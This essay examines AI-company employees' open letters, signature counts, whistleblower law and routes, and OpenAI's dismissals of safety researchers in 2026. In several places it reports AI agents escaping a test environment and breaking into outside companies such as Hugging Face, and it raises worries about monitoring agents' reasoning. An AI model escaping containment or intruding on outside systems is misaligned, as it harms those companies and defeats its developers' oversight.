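An early report by The Decoder gave about 175 signers at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. By 28 February there were 573 at Google and 93 at OpenAI, or 666 in all, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand. This rise resembles the chain of thresholds in Granovetter's model, where each person joins once enough others have, but the totals can't separate that effect from other causes. During the same days, press coverage was spreading the link, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which gave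 people a new reason to sign.

The letter didn't stop either company from dealing with the Pentagon. OpenAI made a deal, which two of its researchers publicly criticised, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. At Google, more than 100 AI staff had separately asked the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits as Anthropic's. Later, more than 560 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work. By then Google was reportedly close to a deal for classified use of its Gemini model, as ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* described.

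The terms of a military contract could rule out both of the uses the February signers opposed, so such a contract isn't necessarily a defeat for them. The Google staff who wrote to Pichai doubted that such terms would be enough. They warned that harmful uses could occur on classified projects without employees knowing.

The low number of signatures at OpenAI may also have weakened the signers' position. The 93 people who signed were around 1 per cent of the company's staff, which could have reassured an executive who had feared a revolt.

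### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reported that employees had circulated the petition inside the companies before its publication on 28 July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

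Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI, which employs some of the signatories, had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Journal du Net's *IA : plus de 1 100 salariés d'Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta et Google* (2026) noted that he didn't sign it himself.

The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, a hostile account in a conservative student newspaper, presents the letter as part of a premeditated campaign by the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI risk. It traces personal and financial ties between the movement and the two nonprofits. Those ties are a good reason to ask who chose the wording and who was invited to sign, but they don't show that any signers were insincere. Altman's remark is more direct evidence of outside influence on the text.

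The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total reached 1,224 by the next day, and Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. About 86 per cent of those people had therefore signed on the first day, whereas most of the February signers joined after the first press reports. The July method is safer for early signers, who didn't have to spend a week among 20 names on a public page. Readers saw more than a thousand names at once, much as they would if a conditional pledge reached its trigger.

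The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer also signed. The companies' own reactions varied:

- Anthropic said that it supported the petition.
- OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on the necessary tools.
- Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.
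- Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival developers the same day, as The Next Web reported.

The letter was easy for companies to endorse because it addressed the government. A direct agreement among competitors to slow down could break US antitrust law, because a court might see it as a deal to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, therefore advises companies to involve the government. So a company could sincerely support the letter and still train its next model at full speed.

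### What share of staff signed

The researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the evening of 28 July with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. The last column below shows his results, which the blogger thezvi published in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The other columns come from a copy of the first day's list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Employer | Signers on the first day | Anonymous signers | Estimated share of staff |
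|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 546 of 5,567 (9.8%) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 350 of 10,473 (3.3%) |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 199 of 10,219 (1.9%) |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | no estimate |

These shares are rough, because LinkedIn counts profiles, which include some former staff and miss staff who never made one. The Google figure is less reliable still. Its headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but its signers come from all over Google and include a security chief at Google Cloud. DeepMind's true share is therefore probably below 1.9 per cent, and the share for Google as a whole is far smaller.

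The headcounts also include salespeople and recruiters, who have little influence over how a company trains its models. If half of each company's listed staff do technical work and all the signers come from that half, the shares would double to about 20 per cent at Anthropic, 7 per cent at OpenAI and 4 per cent at Google. These figures are slightly too high, because some signers work in sales and recruitment.

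People who didn't sign may still have agreed with the letter. Some may never have seen it, and thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff. A tenth of Anthropic's staff signed, so support there could be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. The list shows that 1,134 employees asked for these tools, but it doesn't show what most staff at any of the companies think.

### Named and anonymous signers

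Of the 1,134 signers, 867 gave a name and 267 appeared only as "Anonymous" beside their employer. Outsiders can check the named signatures, since anyone listed falsely could say so, but they have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones. Even if every anonymous entry were false, 867 names would still be impressive.

Anonymity on the public list also doesn't hide signatories from the organisers, who hold information that the list doesn't show. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had chosen to display the pseudonym, which was harmless in his case.

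The share of signers who stayed anonymous is not a reliable measure of how much people fear their employer. Google's 35 per cent is consistent with fear, since the company didn't endorse the letter. But nearly a quarter of Anthropic's signers stayed anonymous even though their chief executive had signed, compared with 18 per cent at Meta, whose chief executive was criticising the companies that supported the letter.

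Perhaps frightened people at Meta didn't sign at all, leaving only the bold ones on the list. Anthropic's list included more of the ordinary staff, many of whom may not want journalists to call them. Others may have worried about a visa, a future employer or online abuse. The two-version survey described earlier, with names attached to half the answers, would measure fear of the employer much better because it would also include people too frightened to sign anything.

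### What a signature shows when the boss has signed

When a company's leaders support an open letter, employees can sign it safely. More of them sign as a result, but each signature is weaker evidence that the signer would ever oppose their employer.

Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are willing to defy management over safety. If management dislikes a letter, perhaps 60 of those 100 sign it, along with 20 of the other 900, so three quarters of the 80 signatories are willing to defy management. If the chief executive signs first, perhaps 80 of the 100 sign, along with 320 of the others, so only a fifth of the 400 signatories are. An organiser who planned a strike from the second list would expect five times as many strikers as from the first, but the number of signatories willing to defy management would have risen only from 60 to 80.

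The two letters of 2026 allow a crude comparison. The February letter asked OpenAI to turn down a powerful customer, and 93 people there had signed it by the end of that month. OpenAI supported the July letter, and 330 signed it on its first day. But at Google, which formally endorsed neither letter, the number fell from 573 to 191. The subject of each letter and who received the link probably mattered too, so the rise at OpenAI can't be credited to endorsement alone.

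Endorsement by a company's leaders can also create pressure to sign. If the chief executive and several co-founders have signed, an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated may add her name to avoid awkward questions. This is preference falsification in favour of caution, and readers can't detect it from a public list of names.

Personal comments beside some of the names show more clearly what the signatories meant. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought careless pacing could do more harm than good. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded that signing didn't mean agreement.

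The signers agreed only that a way of slowing down should exist, which limits what the letter made common knowledge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at every company, and in China and the US, see that everyone else thinks "we need to slow this down". But an employee who reads the list of signers still doesn't know how many of her colleagues would delay the next model.

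Some comments are riskier for an employee than a signature alone. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. A colleague judging whether others would speak up in a launch meeting should give that comment more weight than a dozen signatures without comments.

Leaders' signatures may help in a different way, by making it easier for employees to object. An Anthropic engineer who asks for a delay can now point out that her chief executive has publicly asked for the means to slow down. Her manager will find it harder to treat the request as disloyal, and his colleagues will know about the statement too. She could then need fewer people to join her before she speaks up, even if most of the signers would never join a protest.

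### A broad text or a demanding one

Supporters of the July letter saw its mildness as a strength. Thezvi thought it went about as far as it could without losing important signers. The letter called for preparation instead of immediate action, used the word "pace" rather than "pause", and didn't spell out the worst dangers, so people who disagreed about how soon to slow down could all sign it. A first letter like this also shows organisers whom to approach about a second one.

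Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, called the letter progress but thought it understated the danger. He rejected the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because he thought it presented AI as good and needing only a little extra care. He also found "emerging risks" ambiguous, because he thought the public would take it to mean models that sometimes break out of a test environment, while many signers meant the end of humanity. He suggested asking for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Thezvi also preferred that wording but accepted the milder version because he thought many people would not have signed a letter that included the word "stop".

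Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on what happens after people sign. Psychologists have found that a small show of support can make people either more or less likely to do something larger later. In an experiment that Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported in 1966, 76 per cent of Californian householders agreed to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign if someone had first asked them to display a tiny one, against 17 per cent of those who had not been asked. But *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) found that people who had shown token support for a cause in public were less likely to do something substantial for it later than people who had done so in private. If the second finding carries over to AI companies, some named signers may feel that they have already done their part.

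At least one signer later made a much bigger sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, whose name was on the July list, resigned publicly from Anthropic in September. His case shows that signing doesn't always replace stronger action, but he might have resigned anyway. To test whether it usually does, organisers could first invite a randomly chosen half of the staff to sign, then ask everyone a month later, in a confidential survey, whether they would openly support a delay. If the half invited first were less willing, the letter would probably be replacing stronger action. Conversations between colleagues would blur the difference, but the result would still be better than guessing.

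Who a letter addresses may matter as much as its wording. A reader of thezvi's post argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and doubted that the US government would give an international body any control over AI. The reader is probably right that the government was the harder target, because the signers had no power over it comparable to the threat of 700 people leaving OpenAI. The government was at least willing to intervene, since Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such letters very useful because they give officials cover to act.

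### The letters and the Hugging Face breach

The July letter's effects are hard to isolate. On 21 July, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Much of what people attribute to the letter had already begun before it was published.

On 23 July, Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the breach. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also linked the company's partial pause to the breach. The letter can't have caused the bill, which came first, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have credited the letter with the pause. The letter also didn't introduce the idea of a globally coordinated way to pause, which Anthropic had called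 for as early as 4 June.

The breach came before the letter, but people already misremember the order. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast recorded in September, the writer Jasmine Sun placed the letter first. Someone who relied on her account could easily conclude that staff had issued a warning that events then confirmed, when many of them were reacting to the recent breach. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the breach in his comment as a clear warning sign.

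Some effects are easier to trace, such as the companies' statements of support, which responded directly to the letter. Within days, Fist, Khan and colleagues also responded with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They examined the signers' claims and found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but were less sure how far this would speed up AI or create severe risks. The signers had asked for tools without saying what they should be. Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed setting thresholds in advance and giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research once they crossed one.

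The letter's influence on events later in the summer is much less certain. On 4 September, New York state lawmakers published a letter calling on all frontier developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Amodei published his own call for the industry to slow down. According to Holland & Knight, the two main reasons he gave were AI systems' growing role in building their successors and the Hugging Face breach. The staff letter was not one of them, although knowing that more than 500 of his employees had signed it may have made his call easier to publish.

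## Reporting concerns, disclosing them and resigning over them

Employees who sign an open letter show colleagues what they think. Some employees know something more specific, such as that their company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. They can report it inside the company, take it to a regulator, give it anonymously to a journalist, or resign and speak under their own names. Each route usually requires more personal sacrifice than the one before.

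| Route | Who learns of it | What colleagues can judge it by | Main risk to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | A few managers and investigators | Usually nothing, because they never hear of it | Managers work out who reported |
| Regulator | Officials, and later the company | Little, unless an inquiry becomes public | Retaliation that the law doesn't cover |
| Anonymous disclosure to the press | Everyone | Documents and the reporter's record | Dismissal for leaking |
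| Public resignation | Everyone | A name, and what the person gave up | Lost pay and shares, and wary future employers |

### Inside the company

OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. Staff can go to their manager, HR, Compliance or Legal, or report anonymously to an Integrity Line that has run 24 hours a day since April 2024. The Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible breaches of law or policy, and some issues may reach the board's audit committee. The policy forbids retaliation and recognises a right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and California's attorney general.

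The Information reported that the update followed similar steps by Anthropic. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. Reports about that officer's conduct would go to the board. Anthropic also said that non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

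OpenAI's security team helps to handle internal reports, which may put employees off making them. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases drawn from press reports, recounts that the team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen leaked information. An employee may wonder whether the same tool could identify who made a report. Having an outside firm remove identifying details before anyone at OpenAI read a report would be more reassuring than a promise not to try to identify the employee.

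Internal reports also don't correct pluralistic ignorance, because 40 people could each report that testing is rushed without learning that the others had. A company could partly fix this by publishing every quarter how many reports it received on each subject and how many it upheld.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

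- provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously
- update the person who reported every month on the state of the investigation and on any action taken
- share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing

The Act protects a covered employee who discloses information if she has reasonable cause to believe it shows that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act's own transparency rules. She must disclose it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. No frontier developer, large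 or small, may retaliate against her for the disclosure or use a contract to prevent it. If she sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

The definitions of "covered employee" and "catastrophic risk" are narrow. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who discovers that a test was skipped may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of law. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a specified kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

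The transparency rules may be the more useful basis for a report. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A tester who finds that her company skipped a check promised in its framework can therefore report a breach of the law without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Workers may go straight to a regulator. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example if earlier reports led to no appropriate action or if the danger to the public is imminent. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for talking to the press.

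### Going to a regulator

A regulator can demand documents and question executives under oath, which no colleague or journalist can do. But an employee's report to a regulator usually has to be about a breach of law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use to worried OpenAI staff in 2024 because the risks they feared weren't illegal.

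A federal bill would narrow that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. According to the Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, not only safety staff. It would also treat a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety as a reportable violation.

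The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley had tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027. A larger House package, introduced in April, also includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

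Colleagues rarely hear about a complaint to a regulator while officials are investigating it, so although the complaint may force a company to change, it can't show other worried employees that someone else has acted.

### An escrow for three reporters

An employee may hesitate to use either route because she fears being the only one. Ayres and Unkovic's information escrow addresses this fear by having a custodian hold her report until a set number of matching reports arrive, then pass them on together. One of their main examples was sexual harassment, where several victims of the same person may each be waiting for another to speak first.

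Suppose a developer says it tested the final version of a model for its ability to help build weapons. Three employees each have a reason to doubt this, but they have never discussed it. Priya ran the tests on an earlier version. Tom drafted the safety report, and his manager told him to leave out the version number. Lena runs the computing cluster and can find no record of a test on the final version.

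1. In March Priya files a report naming the model, the test and the problem, to be released only if two others report the same thing. The custodian checks that she works there, records the date and tells nobody.
2. In April Tom files a matching report. The custodian still does nothing.
3. In May Lena files the third. The custodian sends all three to the board's audit committee and the state attorney general on the same day.

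Three reports are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a director initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the company skipped the test, and each report is five times as likely if the company skipped it as if it didn't. One report raises her estimate to 56 per cent, two raise it to 86 and three to 97. This calculation assumes that the reports are independent. If all three people had based their reports on the same rumour, the three together would be little stronger as evidence than one report. The escrow also helps keep the reports independent, because each person wrote theirs before knowing about the others.

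The number of reports needed for release involves a trade-off. If six people know about the problem and each has a 30 per cent chance of filing, the chance of getting at least three reports is 26 per cent, and the chance of getting at least two is 58 per cent. If only four people know, the chances are 8 and 35 per cent. A high threshold is therefore most likely to fail when few people know about the problem. Priya's report also sat unread for two months while customers were using the model. An expiry date would help. After two weeks, for example, the custodian could ask her whether to send her report without waiting for others.

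A reporting system can match harassment reports by the name of the accused. Safety reports are harder to match because engineers may describe the same skipped test in different words. A form with fixed fields for the model, the test and the kind of failure would allow the system to match most reports of the same problem.

A report held by a private custodian hasn't reached any of the recipients listed in SB 53, so the Act probably doesn't protect it, and giving confidential details to an outsider may break company rules. An escrow run by the attorney general's office would avoid much of this legal risk, because filing a report there would itself be a disclosure to the attorney general.

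### Telling a journalist anonymously

Press reports reach everyone at a company at once, so they are the first of these routes that can create common knowledge. How far colleagues believe them depends largely on whether there is a document, because executives can dispute the claims of unnamed sources much more easily than they can deny a company document. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta policy of about 200 pages, approved by the company's lawyers, that allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the policy existed and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, as AIWI recounts. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days. AIWI lists congressional scrutiny among the consequences but no change at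 OpenAI.

AIWI tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, and 16 of them concerned AI safety. According to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, the group reviewed more than 70 cases and chose 22 to publish, made up of those 16 and six in which the whistleblower was named. It worked from public sources and didn't ask the companies to corroborate the cases.

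The 16 cases are therefore a useful catalogue, but "16 of 30" can't be treated as a rate. It leaves out concerns that never reached print, and AIWI defines safety concerns broadly enough to include delays to an OpenAI data-centre project. AIWI's counts are also inconsistent, with six cases attributed to OpenAI and five to xAI in its summary but seven and six in its list. AIWI adds that the 16 cases outnumber all the named cases it documented over nearly a decade. That may reflect a growing fear of being named, but newspapers also covered AI companies far more closely in 2025 than before.

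A leak is riskier than an internal report because the company has a legitimate reason to look for the source. OpenAI has dismissed people over alleged leaks. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that the company reportedly fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024.

### The exit agreements of May 2024

People who leave a company can speak more freely, unless they have agreed not to. On 17 May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade anyone who signed it to mention that it existed.

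Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and AIWI says it was 85 per cent of his family's net worth. People had reason to believe him because he took that risk before he knew whether anyone would support him.

OpenAI reversed its position within a week. On 18 May Sam Altman wrote that the clause on cancelling equity "should never have been" in any document and that he hadn't known about it, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power, some with Altman's signature. On 23 May the company told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

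The secrecy clause had kept former staff close to pluralistic ignorance, since none could safely ask whether the others also resented what they had signed. Once the terms were public, a quick reversal was more likely because the documents established the facts, every current employee could imagine losing her own shares, and OpenAI gave up very little by dropping the clause. A company would give up much more by delaying a model, so the episode is a poor guide to how quickly it would agree to a demand for delay.

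### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* summarised the letter's four requests. The table shows how far companies and legislators had met them by late November 2026.

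| Request | Progress |
|---|---|
| No agreements that stop staff criticising the company over risks | Largely met at OpenAI, which dropped its clause shortly before the letter. SB 53 bans contracts that block protected disclosures. |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met. OpenAI has an anonymous line, and directors of large developers must see reports quarterly. Neither arrangement includes an independent expert body. |
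| A culture of open criticism | Disputed, most recently over OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. |
| No retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed | Not met in the United States. EU law gives some protection. |

The letter's weakness was its lack of detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's comments to the New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. According to AIWI's summary of a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety committee. This appears to be the same episode. If so, the complaint had some basis, but readers in June 2024 knew only that some unnamed employees believed it and that Microsoft denied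 it.

Platformer also observed that the signers may have been vague because their confidentiality agreements required it. Former employees who warn in public often can't lawfully reveal the details that would convince a sceptical colleague.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dates his announcement to Monday, which would be the 7th. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

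Jacob Coxon's colleagues had good reason to think he was sincere when he resigned from Anthropic. He left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which a slowdown could make less valuable.

They learned much less about Anthropic. Coxon said he hadn't personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, and that he was worried about the industry's direction. His post showed colleagues how strongly he held a view that many of them had already heard, but it contained no new facts about a model or a broken rule.

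Two senior employees then supported him publicly while staying in their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably pursue what people want. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that employees tended to be more worried the more senior they were. These posts may have mattered more than the resignation to junior researchers deciding whether to speak up, because they showed that people could say such things publicly and, at least for the moment, keep their jobs.

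thezvi called Coxon the tipping point of a preference cascade, a run of people speaking or acting because others did so before them. Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon, so his post clearly prompted theirs. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, described himself as joining a parade of former colleagues, which fits the idea as well.

The wider claim, that public resignations lead others to speak out, is harder to support. El Observador counts Coxon as the twelfth person to leave OpenAI or Anthropic with a public warning. Six of the earlier eleven left OpenAI between February and June 2024, but the list has only two more that year and none in 2025. A cluster of resignations can therefore die out. The 2026 wave also had an obvious common cause in the Hugging Face breach. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that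 the breach contributed to Coxon's decision. If it separately convinced a dozen people that the danger was serious, they would have spoken out at about the same time without influencing one another.

More than a thousand employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks before Coxon left. He probably made some people who already agreed with him more willing to act. Confidential survey answers from August would help show whether he also prompted the rest to act.

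### OpenAI's three dismissals

Three weeks after Coxon's resignation, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Curi dated the dismissals to 1 October. The Wall Street Journal broke the news that Thursday, after OpenAI had told its staff, so some or all of the dismissals may have come slightly earlier. The three researchers published a letter and their own accounts on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day.

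OpenAI first told the Journal that its investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the researchers had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. In its statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their letter. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The statement gave no details of what the researchers had done.

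The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, but he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

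Their letter also addressed two rumours, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor, and said that when Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told an executive.

Nobody has published evidence that would settle whether the accusations are false, as the Astral Codex Ten essay suggests they are. The researchers answered OpenAI's vague accusation with specific denials, which counts somewhat in their favour, but they may not know everything the investigation found.

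Both accounts could also be partly true. The letter says the three acted "within the working norms of the time". Perhaps they broke a written rule that many people ignored, and OpenAI enforced it only against them. The accusation would then be accurate, but the dismissals could still be retaliation. The most important question is whether other employees who shared similar information kept their jobs.

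SB 53 might only partly help the researchers. METR isn't a public authority or a manager at OpenAI, so the Act doesn't protect conversations with it. Korbak's warnings to his superiors may have qualified for protection, if he reasonably believed they showed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If he could show that those warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway.

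### What the remaining staff learn

Employees can't tell from OpenAI's statement which conduct to avoid. Suppose a researcher sends 100 messages a year to outside evaluators and thinks each has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule that nobody has explained to her. By that estimate, she has a 63 per cent chance of breaking it at least once in the year. She may well stop writing to them, even if every message would have been acceptable. If OpenAI had said that the three sent out a particular kind of file, she could avoid sending such files and carry on with the rest of her work.

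OpenAI's refusal to give details is weak evidence about its motives, since a company with a good case might also want to protect privacy or prepare for a lawsuit. But Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to raise any specific concerns with the three directly, which makes privacy a less convincing reason for not telling them.

Staff will also interpret the dismissals in light of earlier ones. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Each case could have an innocent explanation, but employees who can't check any of them will probably still conclude that objecting is dangerous, and they know their colleagues have read the same news.

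Publicity can also work against the company. Wang urged employees to take a stand, and a dismissal that looks unfair gives people a reason to act together, which a general worry about AI may not. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue a pause in OpenAI's work on its models until independent oversight existed. No public evidence yet shows whether OpenAI's staff became more or less willing to speak. Comparing the monthly number of reports to the Integrity Line before and after 1 October would give a rough indication.

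### The case for keeping secrets

Companies have good reasons to punish some leaks. A description of a new training method could help a rival or a hostile government build a dangerous model sooner. Details of how a company monitors its agents could help someone evade the monitoring. OpenAI's policy bars staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cites national security as a reason.

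Confidentiality also makes outside scrutiny possible. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face breach. If employees gave evaluators more than the company had agreed to share, executives would have a reason to let in fewer evaluators. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to justify doing so. The company replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

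These reasons justify rules about secrets, but the company need not be the only judge of who broke them. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show the danger of leaving such matters to the companies. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so has a side in the dispute, but an independent review would also help OpenAI if its account is accurate. The company and the three researchers could jointly choose a retired judge to read the investigation in private. The judge could then publish whether the rule existed in writing, whether each researcher broke it, and what happened to others who had done the same, without revealing any of the information the researchers were accused of mishandling.

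## Staff organisations and legal protection for acting together

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that no military would ever use DeepMind's technology, and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence the company built. The board met once, in 2015, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that Google quietly removed that promise from its website in February 2025.

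The 2018 protesters at Google won a promise from the company, but their petition did not create an organisation that could object when Google dropped the promise seven years later. A standing organisation, such as a trade union or an informal staff council, can keep a dated list of what executives have promised and ask about each item until someone answers. Its members can check some of the answers themselves. If a company says that outside evaluators now have the same access as employees, a member can ask an evaluator which systems she can open. Even so, the Alphabet Workers Union, which has existed since 2021 and represents a small minority of Google's staff, did not stop Google from dropping the promise.

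An organisation that acts more than once also gives employees evidence of how many members follow through. Suppose a staff group asks its 300 members to question their managers about a launch on the same day, and 240 do. Two months later it asks them to refuse weekend work, and 180 do. Colleagues now know that 80 per cent of members followed through when the sacrifice was small and 60 per cent when it was larger. A three-month stoppage would require a far greater sacrifice, so the rate would presumably be lower again, but these figures are much better evidence than a list of signatures.

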